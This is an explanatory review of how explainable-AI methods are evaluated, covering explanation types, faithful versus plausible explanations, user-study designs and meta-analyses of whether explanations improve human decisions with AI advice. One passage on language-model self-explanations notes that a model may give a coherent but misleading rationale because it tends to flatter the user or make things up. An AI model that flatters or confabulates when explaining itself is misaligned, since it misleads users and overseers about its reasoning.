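# Whether explanations help people work with AI agents: task performance and subjective trust in explainable AI evaluations

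## Agents, explanations and the experiments that test them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research develops ways to show people why an AI system gave the output it did. Much of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that advise a person or act towards a goal, from question-answering assistants to programs that operate a web browser. An explanation is information that a person sees about why an agent advised or did something. Researchers test explanations by measuring what people achieve with the agent's help and by asking them what they think of the agent, and the results of these two methods often differ.

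Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave people short puzzles of everyday reasoning. In one, participants decide whether a pet is a dog, a cat, a hamster or a fish. The clues are that it gets a scoop of food at 8 in the morning and 6 in the evening, its space in the house needs a weekly clean that takes under an hour, and it goes to the vet every six months. A virtual agent suggests an answer. For example, it might suggest the hamster and add that the weekly cleaning was the detail that counted most. Participants then accept or reject the agent's advice by picking an animal. They already know from practice questions that the agent is sometimes wrong.

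A researcher can measure objective performance, meaning what people achieve against a known standard, by comparing how many puzzles they get right with and without the explanation. The researcher can also collect subjective ratings by asking people in a questionnaire whether they trusted the agent, understood it or found it easy to use.

It is easy to see why a designer might treat these as one question. An explanation makes the agent easier to understand, people trust what they understand, and people who trust good advice follow it and do better. The trouble is in the last step, because someone who trusts the agent more may also follow it into its mistakes. In the game-like experiment of *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants were more accepting of even the less accurate of two AI systems if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge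 it. (The sample was of moderate size and the trust self-reported.)

Buçinca and colleagues, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), measured both trust and task performance in a study where participants judged the fat content of plates of food. Participants trusted the AI more when its explanations used examples than when they used a general rule (3.55 against 3.40 on the trust scale), and 62% preferred to work with the example-based AI. Their average performance was 0.64 with both. A designer who had only the questionnaire would have picked the example-based AI and expected better decisions from people using it. Gyevnar and Towers, in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), argue more generally that subjective measures capture users' opinions but don't establish whether an explanation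 works for a given problem.

### The main kinds of explanation

Most experiments draw on a fairly small stock of explanation types. The examples below are invented, and carry on with the pet.

| Kind | What the person sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each part of the input counted towards the output | Weekly cleaning 0.6, feeding times 0.3, vet visits 0.1 |
| Counterfactual | A change to the input that would have changed the output | If the pet needed two walks a day, the answer would be "dog" |
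| Example-based (or case-based) | Similar past cases with their known answers | An earlier pet whose cage needed a weekly clean was a hamster |
| Decision tree | A flow chart of true/false checks that ends in the output | Lives in an enclosure: true. Lives in water: false. Hamster |
| Confidence score | The probability the agent gives to each answer | Hamster 85%, cat 10%, dog 5%, fish 0% |
| Natural-language reason | A sentence giving a ground for the output | "Hamster, because its space needs cleaning every week" |
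| Trace | The agent's plan, reasoning steps and actions | Opened the vet's calendar; found no slot on Friday; booked Monday |

Types of explanation differ in what they let a person check. A person can follow a decision tree's branches by hand, compare past cases with the present one, or use a counterfactual to infer what the answer depended on. Feature importance lets people see whether the weights match their expectations, though Silva and colleagues warn that such weights show correlations between features and outputs and do not imply causation. A confidence score indicates only how sure the agent is, without giving reasons, and it can change considerably when the input changes slightly.

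The boundaries between types of explanation are loose. For example, "85% of experts agreed on this answer" is a confidence score written as a sentence. Feature importance can describe a single output (a local explanation) or the model's behaviour in general (a global one). Researchers also disagree about which types to include. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier experiments. It covers only feature-based, counterfactual and example-based explanations.

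### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Nothing in the table guarantees that an explanation accurately describes the agent. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process, from plausible ones, which convince people. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a model with an added text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator produces the kind of reasons people give, but nothing ensures that those reasons reflect what the model computed.

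An explanation can also be plausible when the answer is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), by the same two researchers, defines plausibility as being convincing towards the model's prediction, whether or not the model was correct. The pet puzzles were designed so that whenever the agent suggested a wrong answer, the explanation supported that answer.

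A person can read a small decision tree or a short list of rules directly, so these models hardly need a separate explanation. Larger models usually need a separate method that produces an explanation after the fact. With language models, users can also ask the model why it answered as it did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls these self-explanations "questionably faithful". The model writes the explanation by the same process that produced the answer, without access to information about that process. It may also give a coherent but misleading rationale because it tends to flatter the user or make things up.

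*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a language model's self-explanations helped other models predict its behavior. Predictors given the explanations were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate than without them, and for the best models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusions were the same when the predictors saw the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

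Both positions can be true, because an explanation may contain information about what a model will do next without describing how it computed its last answer. The predictors here were also models, so human readers could gain more or less from the explanations.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

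The least demanding level of evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call functionally-grounded, involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property to stand for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses, and scores the method on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model, though it may also suit immature methods or cases where such experiments would be unethical.

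Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one (other researchers call this a proxy task). Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would produce a different output.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do all or part of the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or researchers judge a homework-hint system by students' later test scores. This kind of evaluation takes the most time and effort, but it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose.

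They advise researchers to match their claims to their evaluations. If lay people can predict a model's output from its explanations, that supports a general claim about how well people understand such explanations, but is only weak evidence that doctors will make fewer errors.

These levels are separate from the distinction between performance and ratings. Human-grounded evaluations can ask people to choose the better of two explanations, which is a matter of opinion, or to predict the model's output, which has a right answer. A hospital trial could be at the most realistic level and still measure only how much the doctors liked the system.

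Only about 20% of XAI evaluations involve human subjects, according to an estimate cited in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies. Stumpf also complained that too few evaluations involve people in *Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?*, a talk at a Dagstuhl computer-science seminar, and added that the field lacks consistent measures for those that do.

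### How a user study works

A user study compares conditions, which are versions of the experience that differ in one respect, such as the kind of explanation. Ideally, one condition has no explanation, so that researchers can tell whether any explanation is better than none. Researchers assign participants to conditions at random. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked decision trees might already be better at puzzles. Random assignment tends to balance such differences across the groups, though some imbalance can remain by chance.

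In a between-subjects design, each participant experiences only one condition. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, randomly assigned each participant to receive a full explanation, a contrastive explanation (why the agent took one action rather than another) or no explanation. All three groups rated their trust in the system, but only the two that saw explanations could rate explanation quality. This minor problem recurs in such experiments because some questions don't apply to participants who saw no explanation.

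Rong and colleagues found that slightly over 55% of the studies they surveyed used between-subjects designs. These designs need many participants, from about 30 up to 1,250 in a study with five conditions. Around 30% of the studies used a within-subjects design, in which every participant goes through all the conditions. Because each person serves as their own comparison, these studies need fewer participants, which suits research on specialists who are hard to recruit. One such study had fourteen medical professionals, and another had five radiologists.

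In a within-subjects study, a participant who does better in the second condition may have benefited from the explanation or from practice in the first. Haag left these studies out of his meta-analysis because such carryover makes their effects hard to compare with those from separate groups.

The remaining 15% or so mix the two. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) is an example from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials. Each participant used the system without and with an explanation, but saw only one of three formats (visual, rules or language). Trust rose when an explanation was present, in the within-subjects comparison, but did not differ significantly between formats in the between-subjects comparison across 213 people.

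Who writes the explanations also matters. Silva and colleagues ran a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which researchers write by hand what the agent appears to produce. They wrote all their explanations this way to keep them relevant and of high quality, and refined them in pilot studies. This method allows a clean comparison between kinds of explanation, because software faults cannot put one kind at a disadvantage. However, the results apply to well-made explanations, and a working system may do worse. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha raise a related worry that studies of teamwork have relied on agents whose policy, the rule for choosing actions, was written by a programmer. They instead generate explanations from a policy that the agent learned.

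### Reading the results

Experiments score people on different scales, so researchers who want to combine them need a common unit. The standardized mean difference provides one: it divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Hedges' g is a version with a correction for small samples,

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)),

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation pooled over both groups and N is the total number of people. With 20 people the correction shrinks the result by about 4%; with 200 it hardly matters.

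If one group gets 70% of its answers right with the agent's advice alone, another gets 72% with explanations added, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the effect size g is about 0.1. Haag's average effect for adding explanations to an AI's advice is nearly the same, at 0.09. His figure for advice and explanations together, compared with no help, is 0.52. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.52 means that the average person in the better group scores higher than about 70% of the other group. With a g of 0.09, that share is about 54%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

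Any such figure is estimated from a limited number of people, and a confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 intervals computed at the 95% level would contain the true value. Haag's interval for the 0.09 runs from 0.01 to 0.16, so the data are compatible with an average benefit anywhere from almost none to modest. The interval for the 0.52 runs from 0.28 to 0.76, which is well above zero. In a meta-analysis, these intervals describe the average effect across studies, and the effect in a single setting can lie well outside them.

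By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). A non-significant result may mean that the two explanations being compared are equally good, or that the study had too few participants to detect a difference between them.

Rank correlation measures whether two things rise and fall together across people. Researchers rank the participants on each measure and compare the two orders. With no ties, Spearman's version is

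ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the gap between one person's two ranks and n is the number of people. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Among the 286 participants of Silva and colleagues, the correlation between how explainable people found the agent and how much they trusted it was 0.56. Between perceived explainability and the number of correct answers it was 0.15. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in one ranking that goes along with the other, about 31% in the first case and 2% in the second. Both were statistically significant, since a sample of that size can pick up even a faint relation.

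Neither correlation shows that explanations caused anything. Silva and colleagues note that they did not explicitly investigate causal relationships, but they also write that explainability "significantly improves performance", which is more than a correlation can support. The type of explanation was randomly assigned, but participants' opinions of it were not. People who give high marks on every questionnaire will also raise the correlation between any two of them.

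## Task performance: what explanations add to an AI's advice

In most experiments on AI advice with explanations, people make a series of decisions with known right answers, and their objective performance is the share they get right. The decisions are usually between two options, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. Accuracy suits these tasks, but it doesn't measure how long people took or what they learned. Agents that act over many steps need other measures.

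An accuracy score means little until the researcher compares it with something, and experiments differ in what they compare it with.

### Three comparisons

Suppose a researcher gives three groups of people the same choices between two options, and also records what the AI answers on its own. These results are invented.

| Who decides | Decisions right |
|---|---|
| People alone | 60% |
| People who see the AI's advice | 73% |
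| People who see the advice and an explanation | 72% |
| The AI alone | 80% |

People who saw the AI's advice without an explanation scored slightly higher than people who saw it with one. The group with explanations beat people with no help by 12 points, so a researcher who compared only those two groups would report a success for explainable AI. Both groups that received advice scored lower than the AI itself, so they would have done better by accepting all of its suggestions.

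Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A clinic considering its first AI system, one that explains its advice, can learn something from comparing people who use such a system with people who work unaided. A developer deciding whether to add explanations to a working system needs a comparison with people who get the AI's advice without explanations. The AI's score on its own helps in deciding whether a person should have the final say, although the law often requires that a person does.

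Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In the table, that would take a score above 80%. It is a demanding standard when the AI is good. In a two-way choice, a person who overrules the AI either fixes an error or makes one, so the accuracy of the pair is

P = A + f − m,

where A is the AI's accuracy, f is the share of all decisions in which the person overrules wrong advice, and m is the share in which the person overrules right advice. The pair beats the AI only if f is larger than m. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, someone who overrules it at random makes four errors for every one they fix.

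Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), ran an experiment that allows all three comparisons. They recruited 300 people online and gave each one 50 short descriptions of real individuals. Half the participants judged whether a person from US census data had an income above a threshold, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a short rule naming the details that were enough to produce it. All participants learned after each answer whether they were right.

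*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) reports average accuracy by group. On the income task, people got 64% right alone, 70% with advice and 73% with explained advice, while the AI got 84%. On the reoffending task, people got 64% right both alone and with advice, and 60% with explained advice, while the AI got 69%.

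On income, people did significantly better with AI advice than with no help, whether or not the advice came with an explanation. The three-point gap between advice with and without an explanation was not significant. On reoffending, none of the differences was significant. Of the 200 people who had AI advice, 14 did better than the AI on the same cases, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that if they hadn't tested advice without explanations, they might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that explainable AI improves decisions.

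Participants' accounts of their strategy poorly reflected the AI's influence. Of those who had seen its predictions, 80 described using the data and didn't mention the AI, while only 16 said they had mainly used, trusted or followed it. Yet the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of participants' accuracy.

Alufaisan and colleagues also write that low statistical power is not the reason explanations made no difference. That holds for a medium-sized effect, which they planned their sample to detect, but they could easily have missed a small one. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.09.

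### The average effect of an explanation

Pooling experiments is the practical way to look for an effect that small. Haag searched three databases, followed up citations and included 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people chose correctly between two options. He left out experiments in which people predicted the model's output or saw the explanation only after finishing the task.

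Explained advice improved performance by an average of 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (about 4,600 participants) and 0.09 compared with unexplained advice (about 7,700 participants). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice, not the explanations. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues compiled for the second comparison, the standard deviation of individual scores was mostly between 5 and 12 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 corresponds to about half a point to one point of accuracy.

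Even this may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, marking studies down if, for example, they didn't say how they had assigned people to groups or if they dropped eligible participants after assigning them. Seventeen studies were at low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four were at high risk. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones, and these differences were significant.

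Without the high-risk studies, the average effect falls from 0.09 to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer significant. That change is tiny, so the loss of significance shouldn't be given much weight. With or without those studies, the average benefit is probably between zero and 0.15. The effect compared with no help doesn't show the same weakness, since it was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns.

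In some of the studies, people in the "AI-only" baseline saw the AI's prediction along with its confidence score, which is arguably a simple explanation. If the score helps people, Haag's figure understates the full benefit of explanations, because in those studies it measures only what a fuller explanation adds to a brief one.

Earlier meta-analyses found similar averages from fewer experiments. Schemmer and colleagues analyzed nine articles, and Haag (2024) analyzed fourteen in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*.

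| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explained advice vs no help | Explained advice vs advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The estimated effect of adding an explanation has hardly changed since 2022, but the interval around it narrowed as experiments accumulated, until it just excluded zero. The result became statistically significant mainly because the estimate became more precise. The three rows aren't independent confirmations, because the later analyses reuse many of the earlier experiments.

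No type of explanation has been shown to help more than the others. In Haag's 2026 analysis, feature-based explanations had an effect of 0.11 over unexplained advice, example-based ones 0.07 and counterfactual ones −0.02. Only the feature-based effect was significantly different from zero, and the differences between the types were not significant. In Haag's 2024 version, which included fewer studies, feature-based explanations came last at 0.06, behind counterfactual ones at 0.17 and example-based ones at 0.18. Because the ranking changed when more studies were added, it is not much use for design.

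### What the average hides

A near-zero average could mean that explanations do almost nothing everywhere, or that they help in some settings and harm in others. One measure of how much true effects differ between studies (heterogeneity) is I², the share of the variation in results that is not explained by chance differences between samples of people. Haag found an I² of 50% for advice with explanations compared with advice alone, and 86% for advice with explanations compared with no help.

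A prediction interval is easier to interpret because it gives the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. Schemmer and colleagues estimated an interval of −0.59 to 0.74 for adding explanations to advice, which includes both sizeable harm and benefit. If true effects follow a bell curve with the average and spread they estimated, explanations would lower accuracy in about 40% of settings.

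Both ends of that range should be read with caution. The largest benefit came from a task in which people chose insulin doses for diabetes. They were right 73% of the time with example-based explanations and 65% with advice alone, but only 15 people saw those explanations. The largest harm came from the reoffending task of Alufaisan and colleagues, but their own tests, which corrected for multiple comparisons, found no significant difference.

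Haag's larger collection, with 68 estimates of what explanations add to advice, suggests that big effects in either direction are uncommon. When he removed the five estimates that fitted the average worst, I² fell from 50% to 15% and the average became 0.10. Removing the most extreme results will always make the rest look more alike, but a drop that large suggests a small, fairly uniform effect with a handful of exceptions, more than an even mix of successes and failures.

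Opposite effects can also cancel out within one experiment. In a study by Carton and colleagues, summarised by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether online comments were toxic, with or without highlighting of the words that had influenced the AI. Accuracy was about 52% in every group that had the AI's help, but people who saw the highlights tended to miss more toxic comments and raise fewer false alarms. These errors can have very different consequences for a moderator, even though each lowers overall accuracy by the same amount.

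In the same experiment, people who judged the comments without AI got 54% right, slightly more than those who had advice. An explanation can add little when the advice itself isn't helping. A similar problem may explain a difference that Schemmer and colleagues found between kinds of data. Explained advice beat no help by 0.72 when people judged texts, but by only 0.01 when they judged rows of facts and figures. Seven of the eight results for facts and figures come from predicting what criminal defendants would do, so the difficulty of that problem may matter more than the format of the data.

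Haag suggests that how much an explanation helps depends on how well it fits the thinking a task requires. He draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve problems better when information is presented in a way that suits the task. A counterfactual might help someone learn how a system behaves but only slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly. This would explain why no type of explanation is best overall, but it is an interpretation, and he did not measure fit in the experiments he pooled. He also couldn't test several other likely influences, including the AI's accuracy, because too few studies reported them or the studies were too similar.

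### When people and AI together beat both

The measured benefit of explanations depends heavily on how accurate the AI is compared with the people it advises. If the AI is far more accurate, people can raise their score by accepting all its suggestions, so anything that makes them more compliant will look like help. But they have little chance of doing better than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. When accuracy is comparable, a pair can gain a lot if the person and the AI make different mistakes.

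In one experiment, participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered logical-reasoning questions from a law school admission test. According to the averages in Schemmer and colleagues, people working alone got 82% right on the beer reviews, 87.5% on the book reviews and 58% on the law questions. With the AI's answer and a confidence score, they got 89%, 90.5% and 69.5%. The experiment also tested several kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words chosen by an algorithm or by human experts, and accuracy with each was within 1.5 percentage points of accuracy with the confidence score.

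The pairs achieved complementary performance, doing better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't increase it. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Haag, who included the two review tasks in his meta-analysis, instead summarises the experiment as showing that explanations improved on AI advice without them. The averages give little support for that, since on the beer reviews most of the groups with explanations scored slightly below the group with a confidence score.

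The pairs in this experiment did unusually well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the human–AI combinations did worse than the humans alone or the AI alone, whichever was better in that experiment, with an effect of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

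People can do better with AI than without it and still count as a negative result here. In the invented table, people who saw unexplained advice scored 73%, well above the 60% of people working alone, but the result is negative because the AI alone scored 80%. The finding therefore doesn't show that people do worse with AI than without it. The standard is also slightly harsher than it looks. When people and AI perform about equally well, one will sometimes score higher in a given experiment by luck, and the combination then has to beat an inflated score.

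Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations gained when humans were better than the AI at the task and lost when the AI was better, so the average again covers two different situations. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice about it, while weaker ones overrule the AI when it is right. According to an MIT Sloan article, combinations were also more likely to succeed at creating content than the average would suggest. Hardly any research on explained advice covers such tasks.

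*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that find new experiments, extract the results and update a meta-analysis with minimal human involvement. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, human-AI combinations again did worse than the better of humans or AI, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The gap may have grown because AI systems have improved and raised the standard that combinations must meet, but the two analyses also differ in method, and their intervals overlap.

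### Whether people had a chance to learn

The design of the experiments may partly explain these results. People who never find out whether an answer was right have no good way to learn when an AI is reliable, or what its explanations look like when it is wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled (grouped into 74 studies) and recorded the opportunities to learn in each. The typical participant made 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice beforehand. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answers during the main task.

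Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without this feedback, again measuring human-AI combinations against the better of humans or AI alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combinations performed clearly worse, at −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). When people had both, the estimate was positive, at 0.30, but the interval was wide (−0.18 to 0.48). (These are Bayesian intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.) In studies without explanations, they found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

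This is plausible because an explanation draws attention to certain features of a case, and feedback lets people learn over time whether those features are worth attending to. Haag's meta-analysis can't test this because he excluded experiments that used explanations to teach people between tasks.

The evidence is thin, however. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have had better results for other reasons. Five publications in Berger and colleagues' list combined feedback with explanations. They contributed 65 effect sizes to the original meta-analysis, 36 of them from Bansal and colleagues, whose AI was about as accurate as the participants. That alone made complementary performance easier to reach, and participants did about as well with a confidence score as with explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues also gave feedback after every answer, but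 only 4 of their 100 participants with explanations did better than the AI.

A later version of the re-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, is more cautious. It describes the results with feedback as "tentatively higher" and calls for experiments that directly vary people's opportunities to learn.

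## Tested understanding and felt understanding

People can learn when to rely on an agent only if they understand it in some sense. Researchers use "understanding" to mean at least three things: that people can predict what the agent will do (called simulatability), that they know when it will be wrong, or simply that they feel they understand it.

A person can predict an agent's answers, recognize its mistakes, or feel that they understand it without doing the other two. Suppose the agent in the pet puzzles answers "hamster" whenever the pet's space needs a weekly clean. Someone who has learned this rule can predict the agent perfectly, but if they don't know that fish tanks also need regular cleaning, they won't notice when it mistakes a fish for a hamster. Someone else may have learned from experience that the agent is bad at identifying fish, without knowing what it will answer instead.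 Both may feel that they understand the agent, as may someone who knows neither its rule nor its weakness with fish.

*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether people can tell when a model is wrong. Its 139 participants saw a photograph, its correct label and an explanation, and judged whether an image-recognition model had labelled the photograph correctly. They didn't see the model's answer, which was wrong half the time. With the model's confidence scores, participants judged correctly 70% of the time. With five kinds of heat map, which colour the parts of the image that influenced the model, they judged correctly between 53% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

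Heat maps also mostly made people either trusting or suspicious of the model, depending on the method. With Grad-CAM, people recognised 78% of the model's right answers but only about 42% of its wrong ones. With SHAP, another common method, they recognised 78% of the wrong answers but only 34% of the right ones. People did best with confidence scores, which give no reasons for an answer. However, someone who needs an AI's advice usually doesn't have the correct label to compare it with.

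### Predicting an agent that acts

An agent takes many steps towards its goal, so people can try to predict more than one thing about it. Gyevnar and Towers collect prediction tests for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to gather as much reward as possible. They illustrate the tests with a small game in which the agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons.

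| Test | What the person has to work out | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | What the agent will do now | The soldier moves north | It may be easy to guess, and one step reveals little about a plan of hundreds |
| Goal | What the agent is trying to achieve overall | Protect the villager, only kill skeletons, or die as soon as possible | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
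| Sub-goal | What the agent is trying to achieve over the next few steps | Cross the nearest bridge | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label them by hand |
| Change of situation | What would have to be different for the agent to act differently | With the villager three tiles nearer, the soldier has time to attack | Checking that a change is the smallest one that works takes a lot of computation |

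In the goal test, researchers write several reward functions R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, train one agent on each, and ask people which goal a given agent is pursuing. In the last test, the agent's policy π picks the action π(s) in situation s, and the person has to find a changed situation s′ in which the agent acts differently, so that π(s′) ≠ π(s), or takes some specified action.

Three of the four tests rule out explanations that would give the answer away. An explanation that names the next action makes the next-action test trivial, and a full statement of the goal does the same to the goal test. Counterfactual explanations often contain the change that people are supposed to find. Excluding such explanations is a drawback, since "I'm about to cross the bridge" may be exactly what a teammate needs to hear. Sub-goal prediction allows the explanation to mention the next action or the final goal.

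In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the goal test with 100 people, using the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained four agents: one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. Each participant answered four questions with each of four explanations, then rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

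| Explanation | Goals identified | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt that they understood the agent almost as well from the next-action sentence as from the video, but they identified barely half as many goals from the sentence. When they said they were very confident in an answer based on the sentence, they were right 21% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The reward forecast ranked second in accuracy and last in felt understanding.

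Even the forecast's modest success came mostly from one goal. About half the time, people correctly identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life, but their accuracy on the other agents was close to chance. Only that agent received negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it.

Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy and how well they felt they understood, for any of the explanations. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, so individual accuracy was a noisy measure, which makes a correlation harder to find. Several participants also said that the task or the explanations confused them. The comparison between the explanations is more reliable because it uses 400 answers for each.

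### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested how well people could predict the outputs of models that classify texts or records. They explained one set of examples and tested people on another, because in several earlier experiments people had predicted a model's output for the same input that the explanation described. Some explanations include the model's predicted probability, so people could read the answer from them.

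They used two tests. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input, the model's output and the correct answer, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. In both tests the model was wrong as often as it was right, so participants couldn't succeed just by working out the correct answer.

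Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some students predicted whether a model would classify a film review as positive or negative, and others predicted whether it would place a person's income above $50,000. They broke the results down by type of data and type of test, which gave 20 comparisons, and two were significant. LIME, a feature-importance method, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points (2 to 20). Showing a similar past case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 10 points (1 to 18). Chance would produce about one significant result in 20, so this is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

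An explanation can be accurate and still fail to help. In one example, a model judged a film review positive, and one kind of explanation gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The review was then altered to say "teary" instead, among other changes. Because the explanation covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet", people could not tell from it that the model would now judge the review negative.

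Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether people then answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, and the range for income records was nearly the same. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they can't rule out a useful relation, since a change at the upper end of the range would be one.

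The average ratings are also mixed. An explanation that combined the four other kinds got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve predictions. But on the income records, LIME had the highest rating and was the only explanation that clearly helped.

Because these tests take a lot of people's time, some researchers now use language models as the predictors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that such predictors can largely ignore the explanations. Given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, a language model matched the tested model's outputs more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The tested model had got half of the test items wrong, so always giving the correct answer would have scored only 50%, and the language model must have made many of the same mistakes to score higher.

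The usual remedy is to replace the answer names with labels such as "Class 1", so the predictor has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues wrote a dummy explanation that revealed only which label stood for which answer. It outscored all the real explanations they compared it with, although it contained nothing about how the tested model worked.

Good predictions therefore don't show that an explanation is faithful. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, is designed to favour faithful explanations. It tests predictions on questions that differ from the examples, which makes it harder to succeed without information about how the model reasons.

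### One driving rule in four formats

How people feel about an explanation can depend on its format, even when the content stays the same. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) presented the decision rule of a simulated self-driving car as a decision tree, a plain text, a text with simpler language and indentation, or a short program of if–else statements.

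Each of the 231 participants saw one format. They first watched the car drive along a motorway for a minute, then saw four short clips and chose what it would do next from five options. They answered the same four questions again with the explanation in front of them, and finally filled in a questionnaire on usability and trust. Tambwekar and Gombolay counted the correct predictions, and also calculated a score that took confidence into account,

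score = Σ c′ᵢd′ᵢ − Σ cᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is +1 if the person predicted clip i correctly and −1 if not, cᵢ is their confidence from 0.2 to 1, and the primes mark the answers given with an explanation. A confident wrong answer costs more than a hesitant one.

People predicted the car best with the decision tree. They got an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the easier text, and 1.1 more than people with the plain text. The tree and the program also beat the easier text on the confidence-weighted score, but people rated the easier text as significantly more useful than either.

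The tree did about as well as the texts on ease of use, and only the program did worse (one participant called it "functionally useless"). Trust didn't differ significantly between the formats, so the conflict is only between prediction and perceived usefulness. The easier text did better relative to the tree and the program among people with little computer science experience, and only 46 participants reported having any.

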